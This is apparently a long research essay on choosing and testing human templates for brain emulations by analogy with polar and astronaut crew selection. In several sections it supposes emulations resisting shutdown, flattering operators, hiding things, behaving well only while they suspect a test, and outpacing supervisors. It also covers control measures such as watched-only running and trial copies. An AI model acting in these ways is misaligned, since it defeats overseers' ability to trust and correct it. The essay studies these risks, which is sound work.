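Paralysis is good evidence that people can live without much movement or touch, but much weaker evidence about a mind with no body. A paralysed person usually still sees, hears and sleeps, has a heartbeat and working hormones, and lives among other people. In *Appendix K*, an online supplement to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess takes a stronger position than either commenter. He argues that human consciousness depends on both a human body and a human social life, and that a mind uploaded without them might be conscious in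 some way but would not be recognisably human.

Bess's claim would be very hard to test before an emulation exists. The practical disagreement is narrower, because both commenters accept that an emulation needs some way to perceive and communicate. A cautious project would provide sight, hearing and a simple simulated body, then find out how much more was needed. Even with these, an emulation would face a different sort of hardship from a polar winter. Concordia's crew are cold and short of oxygen, but their hands still feel like their own. An emulation could be distressed because its breathing felt wrong, even if it had a warm room with a sea view.

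### When the copy is wrong

The person who winters at a polar station is the same person the psychologists interviewed, but an emulation might differ from the person who was screened. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that small mistakes in the rules by which synapses change could have effects like those of long-term drug use. The emulation might be recognisable as its template but differ in how it learns and regulates its emotions, and have a somewhat different personality. In the worst case, it might be "effectively drunk or insane". The memo notes that antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think.

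Such mistakes would undermine selection if, as the memo suggests, individuals differ mostly in their wiring and largely share the same rules of learning. A mistake in the rules would then affect every emulation, whoever the template was. The calmest candidate might still produce a calmer emulation than the others, but all of the emulations could be unfit for work.

An emulation could have errors that a short conversation would not reveal. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes a scenario in which builders use machine learning to fill in what they don't know about the brain. The result might match a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as it learned in ways no human does. A crew member's strange behaviour after several months suggests stress, illness or a quarrel, but an emulation's might equally come from the software. A psychologist trained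 on human patients might struggle to tell which.

The dialogue compares an emulation that could not form lasting memories to the patient H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after brain surgery. Such an emulation would not remember years of loneliness, so its template's tolerance of long isolation would hardly matter. It might instead keep discovering that it was an emulation and never get used to the idea.

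### Who controls the switch

Crews have some power over the people who direct them. The last Skylab crew argued for a lighter schedule and got one, partly because controllers had no other way to get the work done. But an emulation's operators could pause it, restore it to a more cooperative state, or run a different copy. It would depend on them for every moment of its existence, giving them far more control than any headquarters has over a winter station.

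Participants at the 2023 workshop worried about failed uploads, security breaches and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. One speaker, Robert Long, considered emulations a relatively easy case when debating which software deserves moral concern, because they would be so like humans. People who accept this would want limits on what operators may do, and perhaps someone outside the project whom the emulation could contact.

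But a fast emulation could also be dangerous to its operators. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* describes an uploaded person as "disconnected from humanity" and very powerful, because they could think fast and modify themselves. The essay suggests that this power might corrupt them, or that they might accidentally damage their own values while trying to improve themselves. It still presents a true human emulation as probably worth the risk, given the danger it predicts from other AI. Its main objection is to the partial emulations that researchers would build first, which it argues other people would use to make AI more capable.

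*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is more doubtful about finished emulations. It argues that developers can inspect the inside of a language model more easily than a person's mind, and that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy human might not stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. Good behaviour at a polar station is only modest reassurance, because winter-overs could not rewrite their own minds or fit a month of planning into one night while their supervisors slept, as an emulation might.

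Operators could remove that last advantage by running the emulation only when somebody was watching. If one shift of staff worked a 40-hour week, the emulation would run less than a quarter of the time, and a speed-up of 100 would average about 24 over the whole week.

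## Which selection criteria and procedures carry over to choosing a template?

In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* in late 2023, two people argued about whether uploads would resemble astronauts. One of them, jbash, did not expect many people to volunteer for a procedure that destroys the brain, and thought that anyone who did would probably be "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic".

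The other participant, jacobjacob, apparently the dialogue's host, replied that the existence of astronauts seemed to disprove this. jacobjacob imagined an "uploadonaut", one of the best and brightest people of the age, who would train at length for whatever an upload might experience and then bravely set out on a very important mission. An attempt to generate recruitment posters in the style of 1960s NASA didn't come out well.

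jbash thought the two cases were not comparable at all. Spaceflight does not involve certain death followed by an uncertain "resurrection" with an altered and probably degraded mind. Astronauts who survive get to go home, and those who die do so quickly and completely. jbash had not claimed that nobody would volunteer, only that the volunteers would be unusual, and added that the project could use only people able to contribute to the research, which would leave very few to choose from.

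The reply to this was that people have gone to war, climbed Everest and flown early aircraft at terrible risk. Some were fanatics, but others were sane people who valued something above their own lives. One comment cited 31 climbers "in a row" who died on Nanga Parbat, a Himalayan mountain, before anyone reached the top. That exaggerates the danger, because the 31 died on several expeditions, many of them were hired porters, and plenty of other climbers tried and survived.

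### Who would volunteer?

jbash is right that certain death makes a large difference, but a project could avoid asking for it. Another commenter suggested recruiting people who were about to die anyway. Aurelia, in *Less Dead*, describes a method that the company Nectome has developed for preserving the whole body and brain at the end of life, in the hope of later revival. If such preservation keeps what an emulation needs, people could consent while healthy and be scanned after a natural death, much as organ donors do. Selectors could then consider a candidate's whole life. The drawback is that old age, illness or strong medication may have changed the brain by then, and nobody could ask the candidate any further questions.

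jbash's point about the worst case is harder to answer. An astronaut's suffering ends with rescue or death, while an emulation in distress might keep running for as long as somebody chose. A sensible person could accept a high risk of death and still refuse that. Selectors would need to find out whether a volunteer had understood this risk or had simply not thought about it. The Navy's psychiatrists asked every candidate why he wanted to go to Antarctica, and the question would matter even more here.

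The worry about fanatics also carries over, because people with extreme views could be a small minority of researchers but a large share of volunteers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 per cent of 10,000 qualified researchers are fanatics who would do almost anything for their cause. If half of the fanatics volunteer but only 1 per cent of the others do, the project gets 50 fanatics and 99 other people, so about a third of its volunteers are fanatics. The same effect appears whenever fanatics are much keener to volunteer than everyone else.

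We have a little evidence about who likes the idea of uploading. For *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who uploads his mind while his body dies, then rated their approval from 1 to 7. People sure there is no afterlife averaged 4.6, and those who believed in one averaged 3.9. People who felt strongly that their own lives mattered tended to approve less, but the correlation was only −0.19. The paper also cites earlier findings that people tend to approve more if they have a greater fear of death or score higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others.

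Approving of a fictional scientist is very different from volunteering, so none of this describes the real applicants, but it does suggest things to check. Someone who volunteered mainly out of fear of death might, as an emulation, be unusually unwilling to be switched off. A project also can't assume that it would attract curious adventurers. In *Human enhancement and personality* (Grinschgl, Tawakol and Neubauer, 2022), people who scored higher for openness made more negative assumptions about most of the four kinds of enhancement studied, which included mind uploading.

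### Screening out disorder

Select-out screening carries over fairly well. A severe mental illness could make an emulation suffer and work badly, as it would someone wintering at a polar station, and every copy might have it. This assumes that the emulation inherits the illness, which it probably would if the cause lay in the brain's wiring. An illness caused by something outside the brain, such as an underactive thyroid, might disappear if the model left out the thyroid.

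Family history would deserve more weight in choosing a template than it gets in most crew selection. The Boston sleep laboratory turns away healthy applicants with a severely ill close relative, which seems harsh for a three-month stay. The rule makes more sense for an emulation, which might live through decades of subjective time, long enough for a lifetime risk of 10 or 15 per cent to matter.

Other medical rules exist for reasons that would no longer apply. The American Antarctic programme worries that winter-overs with attention deficit disorder could run out of medication. An emulation's supply could not run out, although its builders would have to simulate the drug's effect on the brain. Height limits like Mercury's would also be unnecessary.

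Psychiatric screening would not solve the problem of fanatics, because fanaticism is not a diagnosis. Suppose selectors had a test that caught 70 per cent of fanatics and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of other people. Applied to the 149 volunteers above, it would reject about 45, of whom 35 (78 per cent) would be fanatics. A much smaller share of rejections would be correct if a test with the same error rates screened polar applicants for rare breakdowns. But 15 fanatics would still pass, making up about one in seven of the 104 people left.

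### Calm people who need little company

Emotional steadiness and a lack of hostility are the traits with the most consistent support in crews, and they are reasonable to want in a template. Their usefulness doesn't depend on details of polar life such as cold or bad food. Selecting for them assumes that copying preserves temperament, at least to the extent that a calmer person gives a calmer emulation.

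The value of a low need for company would depend on how the emulation was run. The American winter-overs who wanted little affection from others tended to do better, but they lived with a few people they had not chosen. The same trait might help an emulation that had to work alone at high speed. It would be much less useful to one with dozens of colleagues running at its own speed, or to one whose operators paused it whenever it was waiting for people.

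Ambition is also hard to carry over as a criterion. A strong need for achievement made men harder to get on with at Navy stations where equipment kept failing, but a research project may need that drive. Selectors who applied the Navy's findings directly might choose a contented person who lacks the ambition to solve the research problem.

### The job before the traits

Job analysis is therefore the procedure that carries over best. It doesn't require an emulation's life to be anything like a polar winter.

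NASA's results show how much a criterion's importance depends on the job. *When people start getting real* (Landon, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which the agency's experts ranked the ability to live in a small group sixth for twelve months on the space station, but second for twelve months in a smaller vehicle with delayed messages. Since the missions were equally long, the experts evidently thought that cramped quarters and slow communication made this ability more important.

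The agencies do not assume that their current criteria will work even for Mars. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* notes that current selection was designed for low Earth orbit, and that it is still an open question which individual differences make someone suitable for longer and more distant missions. Becoming an emulation on a computer would be a far bigger change than going to Mars instead of low Earth orbit.

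Emulations could also have very different jobs, and someone could be an excellent template for one job but a poor one for another. One emulation might check a single long argument and be reset to its saved state at the end of each subjective week. It would need accuracy and clear notes, but hardly any endurance. An emulation that directed its own research for thirty subjective years would need patience, plenty of interests and the ability to abandon a favourite idea. If it worked in a team of fifty, it would also need to get along with its teammates.

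The weakness is that nobody has done any of these jobs. NASA's experts included people who had lived in orbit and could reason from that experience to a trip to Mars. Experts on emulation would be guessing about almost everything, so a project should treat its first list of requirements as provisional and rewrite it once an emulation has done one of the jobs for a while.

### Asking colleagues

Crewmates and supervisors who have spent months with somebody know things that an interviewer cannot learn in an hour. A project might learn even more from colleagues than the Navy does, because an established researcher has worked with dozens of people over many years. The method depends on colleagues being candid and having seen the candidate in situations that resemble the job.

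It also matters what selectors ask them. Landon and colleagues describe a short survey of group living skills, which they tested on 83 people in 24 crews on missions of 45 to 240 days. Crew members rate whether a colleague:

- keeps personal items clean and tidy
- keeps work items clean and tidy
- uses humour appropriately
- appreciates what others know and can do
- considers others' preferences
- would be welcome on another mission.

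Most of these would matter in a team of emulations, but tidiness with belongings such as gym clothes would not. Tidiness at work might matter more than it does on a spacecraft, at least for an emulation that had to rely on its own notes.

Selectors would have to add questions, such as whether the candidate reported mistakes nobody else had noticed, how the candidate treated people who could do nothing in return, and what happened when a junior colleague was right and the candidate was wrong. Former assistants and students would often be better witnesses than famous collaborators. Selectors would have to protect these witnesses, or the fear that has hidden harassment in Antarctica would keep them quiet too.

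### A rehearsal for the template

Before being scanned, a candidate could spend time in an analogue that simulates life as an emulation. The organisers could easily imitate how slow the outside world would seem. For an emulation that runs 100 times faster than a human brain, they would multiply every delay in communicating with the outside by 100. If candidates differ as early as the Mars-500 men did, even a few weeks might show who could tolerate such delays.

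A living person can rehearse the job only at ordinary speed. An emulation running 100 times faster would get through the equivalent of a 45-day stay in NASA's HERA habitat in less than 11 hours of outside time. Over an outside year it would experience 100 years, and no rehearsal could cover more than a tiny part of that. During a rehearsal, the candidate would also still have a body, know that the exercise would end, and be free to leave.

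Analogue studies are hard to learn from. Kopec (2024), in *Human Factors in Space Exploration*, lists small samples, one-off studies, and differences in equipment and routine that make results difficult to repeat. A project could use a rehearsal to let candidates discover that they hated the work and to reject those who did badly, but, like Japan's week in isolation, it would be a poor way to rank the rest. Testing the finished emulation would avoid some of these limits but raise other problems.

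### Selecting again

NASA chooses astronauts once but now assesses their behavioural health every year, and Antarctic programmes can decide after each season whether to take someone back. Repeated assessment should carry over better than any list of traits, because an interview with the template would be out of date almost as soon as the emulation began to run.

An annual check would be useless for an emulation running at high speed. At a speed-up of 100, a subjective century would pass between checks. Staff would have to examine the emulation about every three and a half days to see it once per subjective year. At a speed-up of 1,000, they would have to examine it nearly three times a day, and would have to slow it down to talk to it.

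Selectors also have reason to expect an emulation to change. Rao summarises Maria Avramidou's argument that an emulation's later behaviour and values would depend on its environment, which people could shape for good or ill. If she is right, selectors would want to review each emulation before making more copies of it, running it faster or giving it more control over its own mind, as a programme might try somebody at a summer base before sending them for the winter.

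Repeated selection could produce a population of flatterers even if operators never chose a dishonest template. If operators always made new copies from the emulations that pleased them most, those emulations would make up a growing share of the population. That would be fine if operators were pleased by honest work, but not if they were pleased by agreeable manners and good news.

### Coping and trustworthiness

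Nearly all the practices described so far concern whether a person will stay well, work hard and be tolerable company. A template would also need sound judgement and restraint when nobody could check what it was doing. Crew selectors have much less experience measuring these qualities, which is the largest gap in the comparison.

Agencies do look for some kinds of judgement. *Human and space ethology as a methodology-based solution for interdisciplinary research* lists autonomy and decision-making among the skills sought in astronauts, alongside handling stress and working in a team. But decision-making here means solving problems quickly when help is far away. An astronaut who decides badly usually suffers the consequences along with the crew, and so has a strong reason to decide well. An emulation might lack that incentive if it can harm people in the outside world without harming itself.

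Existing peer ratings would not reveal much about whether a candidate would hide things from the people in charge. Landon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which astronauts' ratings of one another fell into two clusters, group living and job competence. Someone could score well on both and still hide things. The last Skylab crew, who got on well with each other, gave a minor example when they tried to hide Pogue's sickness.

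One part of Mercury's selection did address trust, though psychologists had no role in it. The test pilots already had security clearance. An emulation project could similarly investigate candidates' finances, past conduct and outside loyalties. These checks are worth having, but they mostly concern how people behave when they might be caught and punished, and a fast emulation might reasonably expect not to be caught.

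Some traits that were associated with good ratings in crews, such as deference to authority, could be faults in a template. A deferential emulation might obey whoever controlled its computer, including a thief. It might also keep quiet about a serious mistake by its supervisors, although finding mistakes would be a large part of a safety researcher's job.

A stubborn template would be no better, because operators could not safely run an emulation that resisted every correction. The best candidate would probably accept being stopped or examined but refuse to do something harmful when told to. A general measure of obedience cannot identify such a person, because it does not separate accepting correction from following harmful orders. Selectors would have to look for both kinds of behaviour in the candidate's past, such as accepting an unwelcome audit and refusing an improper order.

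A very low need for other people could help an emulation endure years of solitude, but it might also weaken its ties to the people outside, so that it gradually cared less about their welfare. This is conjecture, and no study of crews has tested it. Wanting little affection is also different from caring little about others, and plenty of solitary people are kind. A careful project would measure the two separately, rather than assume that someone who tolerates solitude well would also be a good guardian.

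Judgement about the research itself is just as hard to select for. One reader of the dialogue predicted that a century of work by ordinary alignment researchers would end in a wrong answer. Another asked whether the same would be true of the top tenth of researchers for "safety mindset" (roughly, the habit of looking for ways a plan could fail), or of many copies of Eliezer Yudkowsky alone, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI. It is a good question, but nobody has a test that ranks researchers on safety mindset and has been checked against how their ideas turned out.

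Psychologists could try to build such a test. They might compare colleagues' opinions of young scientists with how often those scientists later corrected their own errors or were found to have cheated. The criterion would again be the difficulty, because successful cheats do not appear in the records, and a test that predicted recorded misconduct would partly predict who gets caught. For the same reason, a long career without a scandal is only moderate evidence that someone can be trusted alone.

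### One template or several?

Since no test is likely to settle whether a person can be trusted, a project would also have to decide how much to risk on one person. Crew selectors know they should choose a group and not merely a set of good individuals. That aim carries over to choosing templates, but crew selectors have no established method for achieving it. *Human behavior and performance in deep space exploration* lists as open questions which methods could identify compatible or incompatible teams, and whether those methods would raise ethical concerns.

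Emulation projects face a new choice between emulating many different people and making many copies of one. Suppose a project wants twenty emulations, and any template has a 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong. If the emulations come from twenty different people and fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64 per cent. If they are all copies of one person, and failure depends only on the template, then either all twenty fail or none does. The table also includes a compromise, with five copies of each of four people.

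| | Twenty different people | Four people, five copies each | Twenty copies of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 64% | 19% | 5% |
| More than half fail | About 1 in 2 billion | About 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| All fail | Practically never | 1 in 160,000 | 5% |

On average, one emulation in twenty fails in each column, but the danger is quite different. If a single bad emulation could cause a disaster alone, the project would be safer with copies of one person, whom it could also examine far more thoroughly than twenty candidates. If the others could notice a bad emulation and stop it, twenty different people would be much safer, because there would almost always be a large sound majority. Copies could not be relied on to stop each other, because if one talked itself into something dangerous, the other nineteen would be likely to find the same reasons convincing. They would also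 be likely to accept each other's honest mistakes in the research.

The compromise looks attractive, but it might have a social cost, because four sets of identical copies would be subgroups from the first day. *Space exploration and lifestyle medicine*, a review of research on astronauts' health, reports that crews tend to become less cohesive, particularly when subgroups develop.

The figures also depend on what causes failures. Copies of one person would have different experiences and might fail separately, which would make the last column less extreme. Errors in the emulation software could affect every template alike, which would make the first column more extreme. To guard against such errors, a project would have to build some of its emulations by a different method.

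## Could a candidate be tested by running trial copies?

A project that had already scanned somebody could test how their emulation coped with isolation by running trial copies. Operators could save the emulation's state, start many copies from it, and observe them under the planned conditions before giving other copies real work.

The closest human equivalent to a trial copy is a volunteer who returns for another study. According to Amira and colleagues, staff at the Boston sleep laboratory like having former volunteers back because their first stay showed that they can tolerate the conditions. A psychologist still has to reassess them before each study because their circumstances may have changed, whereas a saved emulation would start every trial in the same condition.

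### How a trial would work

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) described most of the method. Its superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, so operators could copy and delete them freely. All copies of a saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties. Testers could therefore give some copies exhaustive psychological tests, put them in staged situations and examine their running software, then apply what they learned to the other copies. Shulman also proposed giving thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education and building the next round from the best performers. Testers could vary living conditions in the same way.

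In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that emulations could afford to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Testers could then restart a candidate from a few minutes before a breakdown, with one thing changed.

A simple trial might go like this:

1. Operators save the emulation soon after it first runs properly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see a case for testing it at this point too, because becoming an emulation may itself change someone's personality and goals.
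2. They start 100 copies in the planned conditions, each with a different run of events, such as late replies, software faults and bad news from home.
3. They count how many copies finish, ask to stop, become ill or give up useful work.
4. They repeat the trial with one condition changed, such as a companion or a nightly pause, or with another candidate.

The events in the second step have to differ between runs. A digital emulation that starts from the same state and receives the same input, including any random numbers its software uses, should do exactly the same thing every time, so a hundred identical runs would give no more information than one.

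### Old problems that trials would ease

Crew selectors have long lacked a good measure of job performance. A trial copy does a sample of the job, so testers can measure its performance directly.

A project that runs trial copies can also observe the candidates it would have rejected. If interviewers ranked five people and the project ran copies of all five, it could check whether the person ranked last really did worst. That would reduce range restriction. Chance could still easily explain small differences, such as one candidate's copies failing in two runs out of 100 and another's in six.

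Trial copies would make conditions much easier to compare. The comparison of two training courses that would take 34 years at Concordia could be done with 34 solitary emulations at a speed-up of 100. It would take under three days, because they could all live through a nine-month winter at the same time. The copies would also start out identical, so differences between people could not hide the effect of the training. But the result might hold only for the person who was copied. Shulman expected some of the methods found through such experiments to depend on the subject's quirks.

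Trials could help tell a troubled mind from faulty software. Linssen and Koene point out that operators could easily run versions of an emulation with different technical settings, such as smaller time steps. If a copy became confused at a coarse setting but stayed well at a finer one, the operators should suspect the software first.

Trial copies would not replace interviews, because candidates have to be scanned before any trial. If the scan destroyed the brain, a project could hardly scan a thousand applicants to see who did best. It would probably compare a few people who had already passed the sort of screening that Feygin and colleagues propose, and those it then rejected could not return to their bodies.

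### What 100 good runs would prove

If 100 trial copies all finish without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. If each run had a 3 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 100 successes would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 4.8 per cent. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate.

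The last column below shows the risk to a project that then ran 20 working copies in the same conditions, if the true failure rate were at the limit.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance that at least one of 20 working copies fails, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Even 100 perfect runs would be consistent with a nearly even chance of trouble, but they would still be far better evidence than any crew selector has had about one person.

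The runs might also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a cost of $40,000 an hour. At that rate, simulating a nine-month winter at five times the speed of a brain would take 55 days and cost about $53 million. A hundred such runs would cost about $5 billion.

These figures apply only to the conditions and durations the project tested. A hundred copies that each spent nine months alone would have lived 75 years between them, but none would have reached a second year. The project can learn how an emulation behaves after ten years only if a copy lives through ten years. If the trial and the real job both ran at top speed, testing the whole job would take as long as doing it, and a project racing against AI might not wait that long.

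Operators could get round this by keeping a few trial copies ahead of the working ones. Hanson expects emulations to learn about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. If the copies ran at 100 times human speed, the trial copies could build up a lead of one subjective year in less than four days. The operators would then have less than four days to act on any problem they saw in the trial copies before the working copies reached the same point.

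If trial copies had proved reliable for a month, the operators could also restore each working emulation to its saved state every month, so that it never ran for longer than the copies had been tested. Shulman suggested something similar, that emulations agree to be deleted after a limited time so that their values could not drift. But as notes from earlier months piled up, the emulation would spend more of each month reading them, and its situation would become less like the one the operators had tested.

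### A copy that suspects a test

A trial copy would have good reason to suspect that it was one. If a project started 100 trial copies and one working copy from the same state, and gave them all the same experiences at first, each would have about a 1 per cent chance of being the working copy.

This matters more for testing trustworthiness than for testing endurance. Somebody who knows they are in an isolation study still gets lonely, although knowing that the study will end may help. But it is fairly easy to behave honestly while you think someone is watching. In Hanson's imagined society, emulations agree in advance that others may sometimes put them in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He predicts that an emulation in an unusual situation will therefore suspect a simulation and be especially loyal.

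Trial copies that suspected they were being tested would provide useful evidence if working copies shared the suspicion. The danger would come from a working copy that became sure its tests were over, because the trials would not have shown how it would behave then.

It would be difficult to hide the test from the copies. The template would have to know about the trials to agree to them, and every copy would remember what the template knew. A project could ask the template for general permission to deceive the copies at some point, without giving details, but the copies would remember that too. The more a project told the template before getting consent, the less naturally the copies would behave. An alignment researcher might be especially hard to test, because they may have designed similar tests for AI systems.

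Testers might try to look inside the copy's mind instead, as Shulman proposed. But Linssen and Koene note that nobody can yet generally decode what neurons' firing patterns mean, so a complete record of a copy's brain activity would not necessarily reveal its intentions.

Trial runs could also miss rare temptations. If the situation that would corrupt an emulation came up by chance in one run out of 1,000, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of 100 runs included it. Testers could stage the situation in every run, but only if they had thought of it and could make it convincing. They could easily let a copy find an unsecured internet connection, but would have much more trouble staging ten years of growing influence over people who had come to depend on its advice.

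### Harm to the copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon said operators could "test and retest somebody, booting them up from the beginning again", though moral objections might prevent it. If a trial copy is conscious, running it until it breaks down would be like locking a person up until they broke down.

There is no agreed way to tell whether an emulation is conscious. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). He said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that suffering in a human emulation is as bad as suffering in a human, and that it is better to assume emulations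 have rights even if we doubt it.

On that assumption, testing could harm many people. A project that tested each of five candidates 100 times under each of four sets of conditions would run 2,000 copies. If copies broke down as often as winter-overs develop psychiatric disorders, about 100 would break down.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine where such testing could lead. A company makes an emulation called Emma and repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or exterminate her enemies. It also tests whether her goals survive betrayal and bereavement. When she chooses badly, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. The last stage, in which many copies interact, takes about 10 billion subjective years.

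Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, and argue that making a mind safe conflicts with treating it well. A mind that understands its situation might behave well only until its release. To check for this, testers have to make it believe it has already been released, which means deceiving it on a huge scale. The company also cannot call deleting Emma self-defence, because it created her knowing the danger.

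A project that only chose between templates could avoid some of this. Much of what happens to Emma results from the company rewriting her mind, which selectors would not need to do. They might still deceive the copies, confine them, make them suffer and delete them afterwards.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting a copy that can be restored from backup is at worst like property damage. Sandberg was more cautious, telling Live Science that death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops somebody's experience and identity. He said an emulation restored from backup would suffer only a "partial death", because it would lose its memories since the backup.

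These arguments are fairly convincing for a copy that has run for an hour. They are weaker for one that has spent a year in isolation, because no backup would contain that year. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) describes a view that memories make someone the same person, but even this view allows deleting copies only if the memories persist. Restoring a backup also doesn't undo pain that a deleted copy has already felt.

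Operators could keep the copies instead. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so 100 retired copies running at a hundredth of working speed would together cost about as much as one working emulation. Copies badly damaged in a trial would be a harder case. Sandberg foresees large numbers of emulation "patients" whom nobody could realistically cure but it would be wrong to switch off. Gizmodo quotes him describing emulations that have rights but whose existence is not worth experiencing, or who cannot say what they want.

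The best argument for trials is that without them the working emulations would face the same risks, and nobody would have learned about those risks beforehand. If operators gave a copy an honest trial of the planned job and looked after it when the trial ended, it would suffer nothing that the working copies would not face anyway. Anyone who found the job acceptable would have little reason to object. Looking for a copy's breaking point or faking a death in its family is much harder to justify, because the job might never involve anything so bad. Bradley and Saad also deny that benefits to later copies could make up for wronging earlier ones, just as giving one person a present does not make up for robbing another.

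Testers could at least stop a run at the first clear sign of distress. The Boston laboratory usually ends a volunteer's participation if they become depressed or anxious, and offers them psychological care afterwards. Stopping early would lose some information, since a few of the distressed copies might have recovered on their own.

### Whether the template can consent for the copy

If the template agreed before the scan to everything the copies would go through, every copy would remember agreeing but could still regret it. People can be enthusiastic about an Antarctic winter in January and regret it by June while remaining the same people. This is a reason to doubt the argument, made by one respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm.

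Shulman's answer is to choose people who would accept deletion. Some might think they survive as long as a similar enough copy does. Others might put a cause first, such as a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Such people may exist, but a project that looked for them would also attract fanatics, whom it ought to avoid.

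Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person as the template. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers on whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third said yes or leaned that way, and slightly fewer said no or leaned that way.

A project would not need to settle whether the copy is the same person as the template. Even if it were, ordinary research ethics would let it change its mind. The Boston volunteers agree to their studies in advance, yet staff tell them at five stages that they may leave at any time. If the copy were somebody else, the template would have had even less right to commit it. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests that an ethics committee could consent for a new digital mind, as parents do for a newborn, with the same duty not to harm it intentionally.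 That duty would rule out running a copy until it breaks down. Unlike a newborn, an emulated adult could answer for itself, so the committee should also ask for its consent.

Winter-overs are a poor precedent for holding a copy to the template's promise. Weather and distance keep them from leaving once the season has closed, and when someone is seriously ill a programme may risk a flight to fetch them. Operators could pause an emulation in a moment, so they would have no such excuse for making it continue. Linssen and Koene raise the possibility that a suffering emulation might ask its operator to end it and destroy its backups, which they compare to euthanasia. A project would need to decide beforehand whether to grant such a request, and would also need to offer a less final option, such as a pause or retirement.

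A trial would still be useful if copies could leave. In one of the Boston laboratory's 39-day studies, 3 of the 27 people who started did not finish, which is evidence about the study as well as about them. Testers could likewise record how many copies asked to stop, and when. But the working emulations would need the same right to leave, or the trial would make the job look easier than it was.
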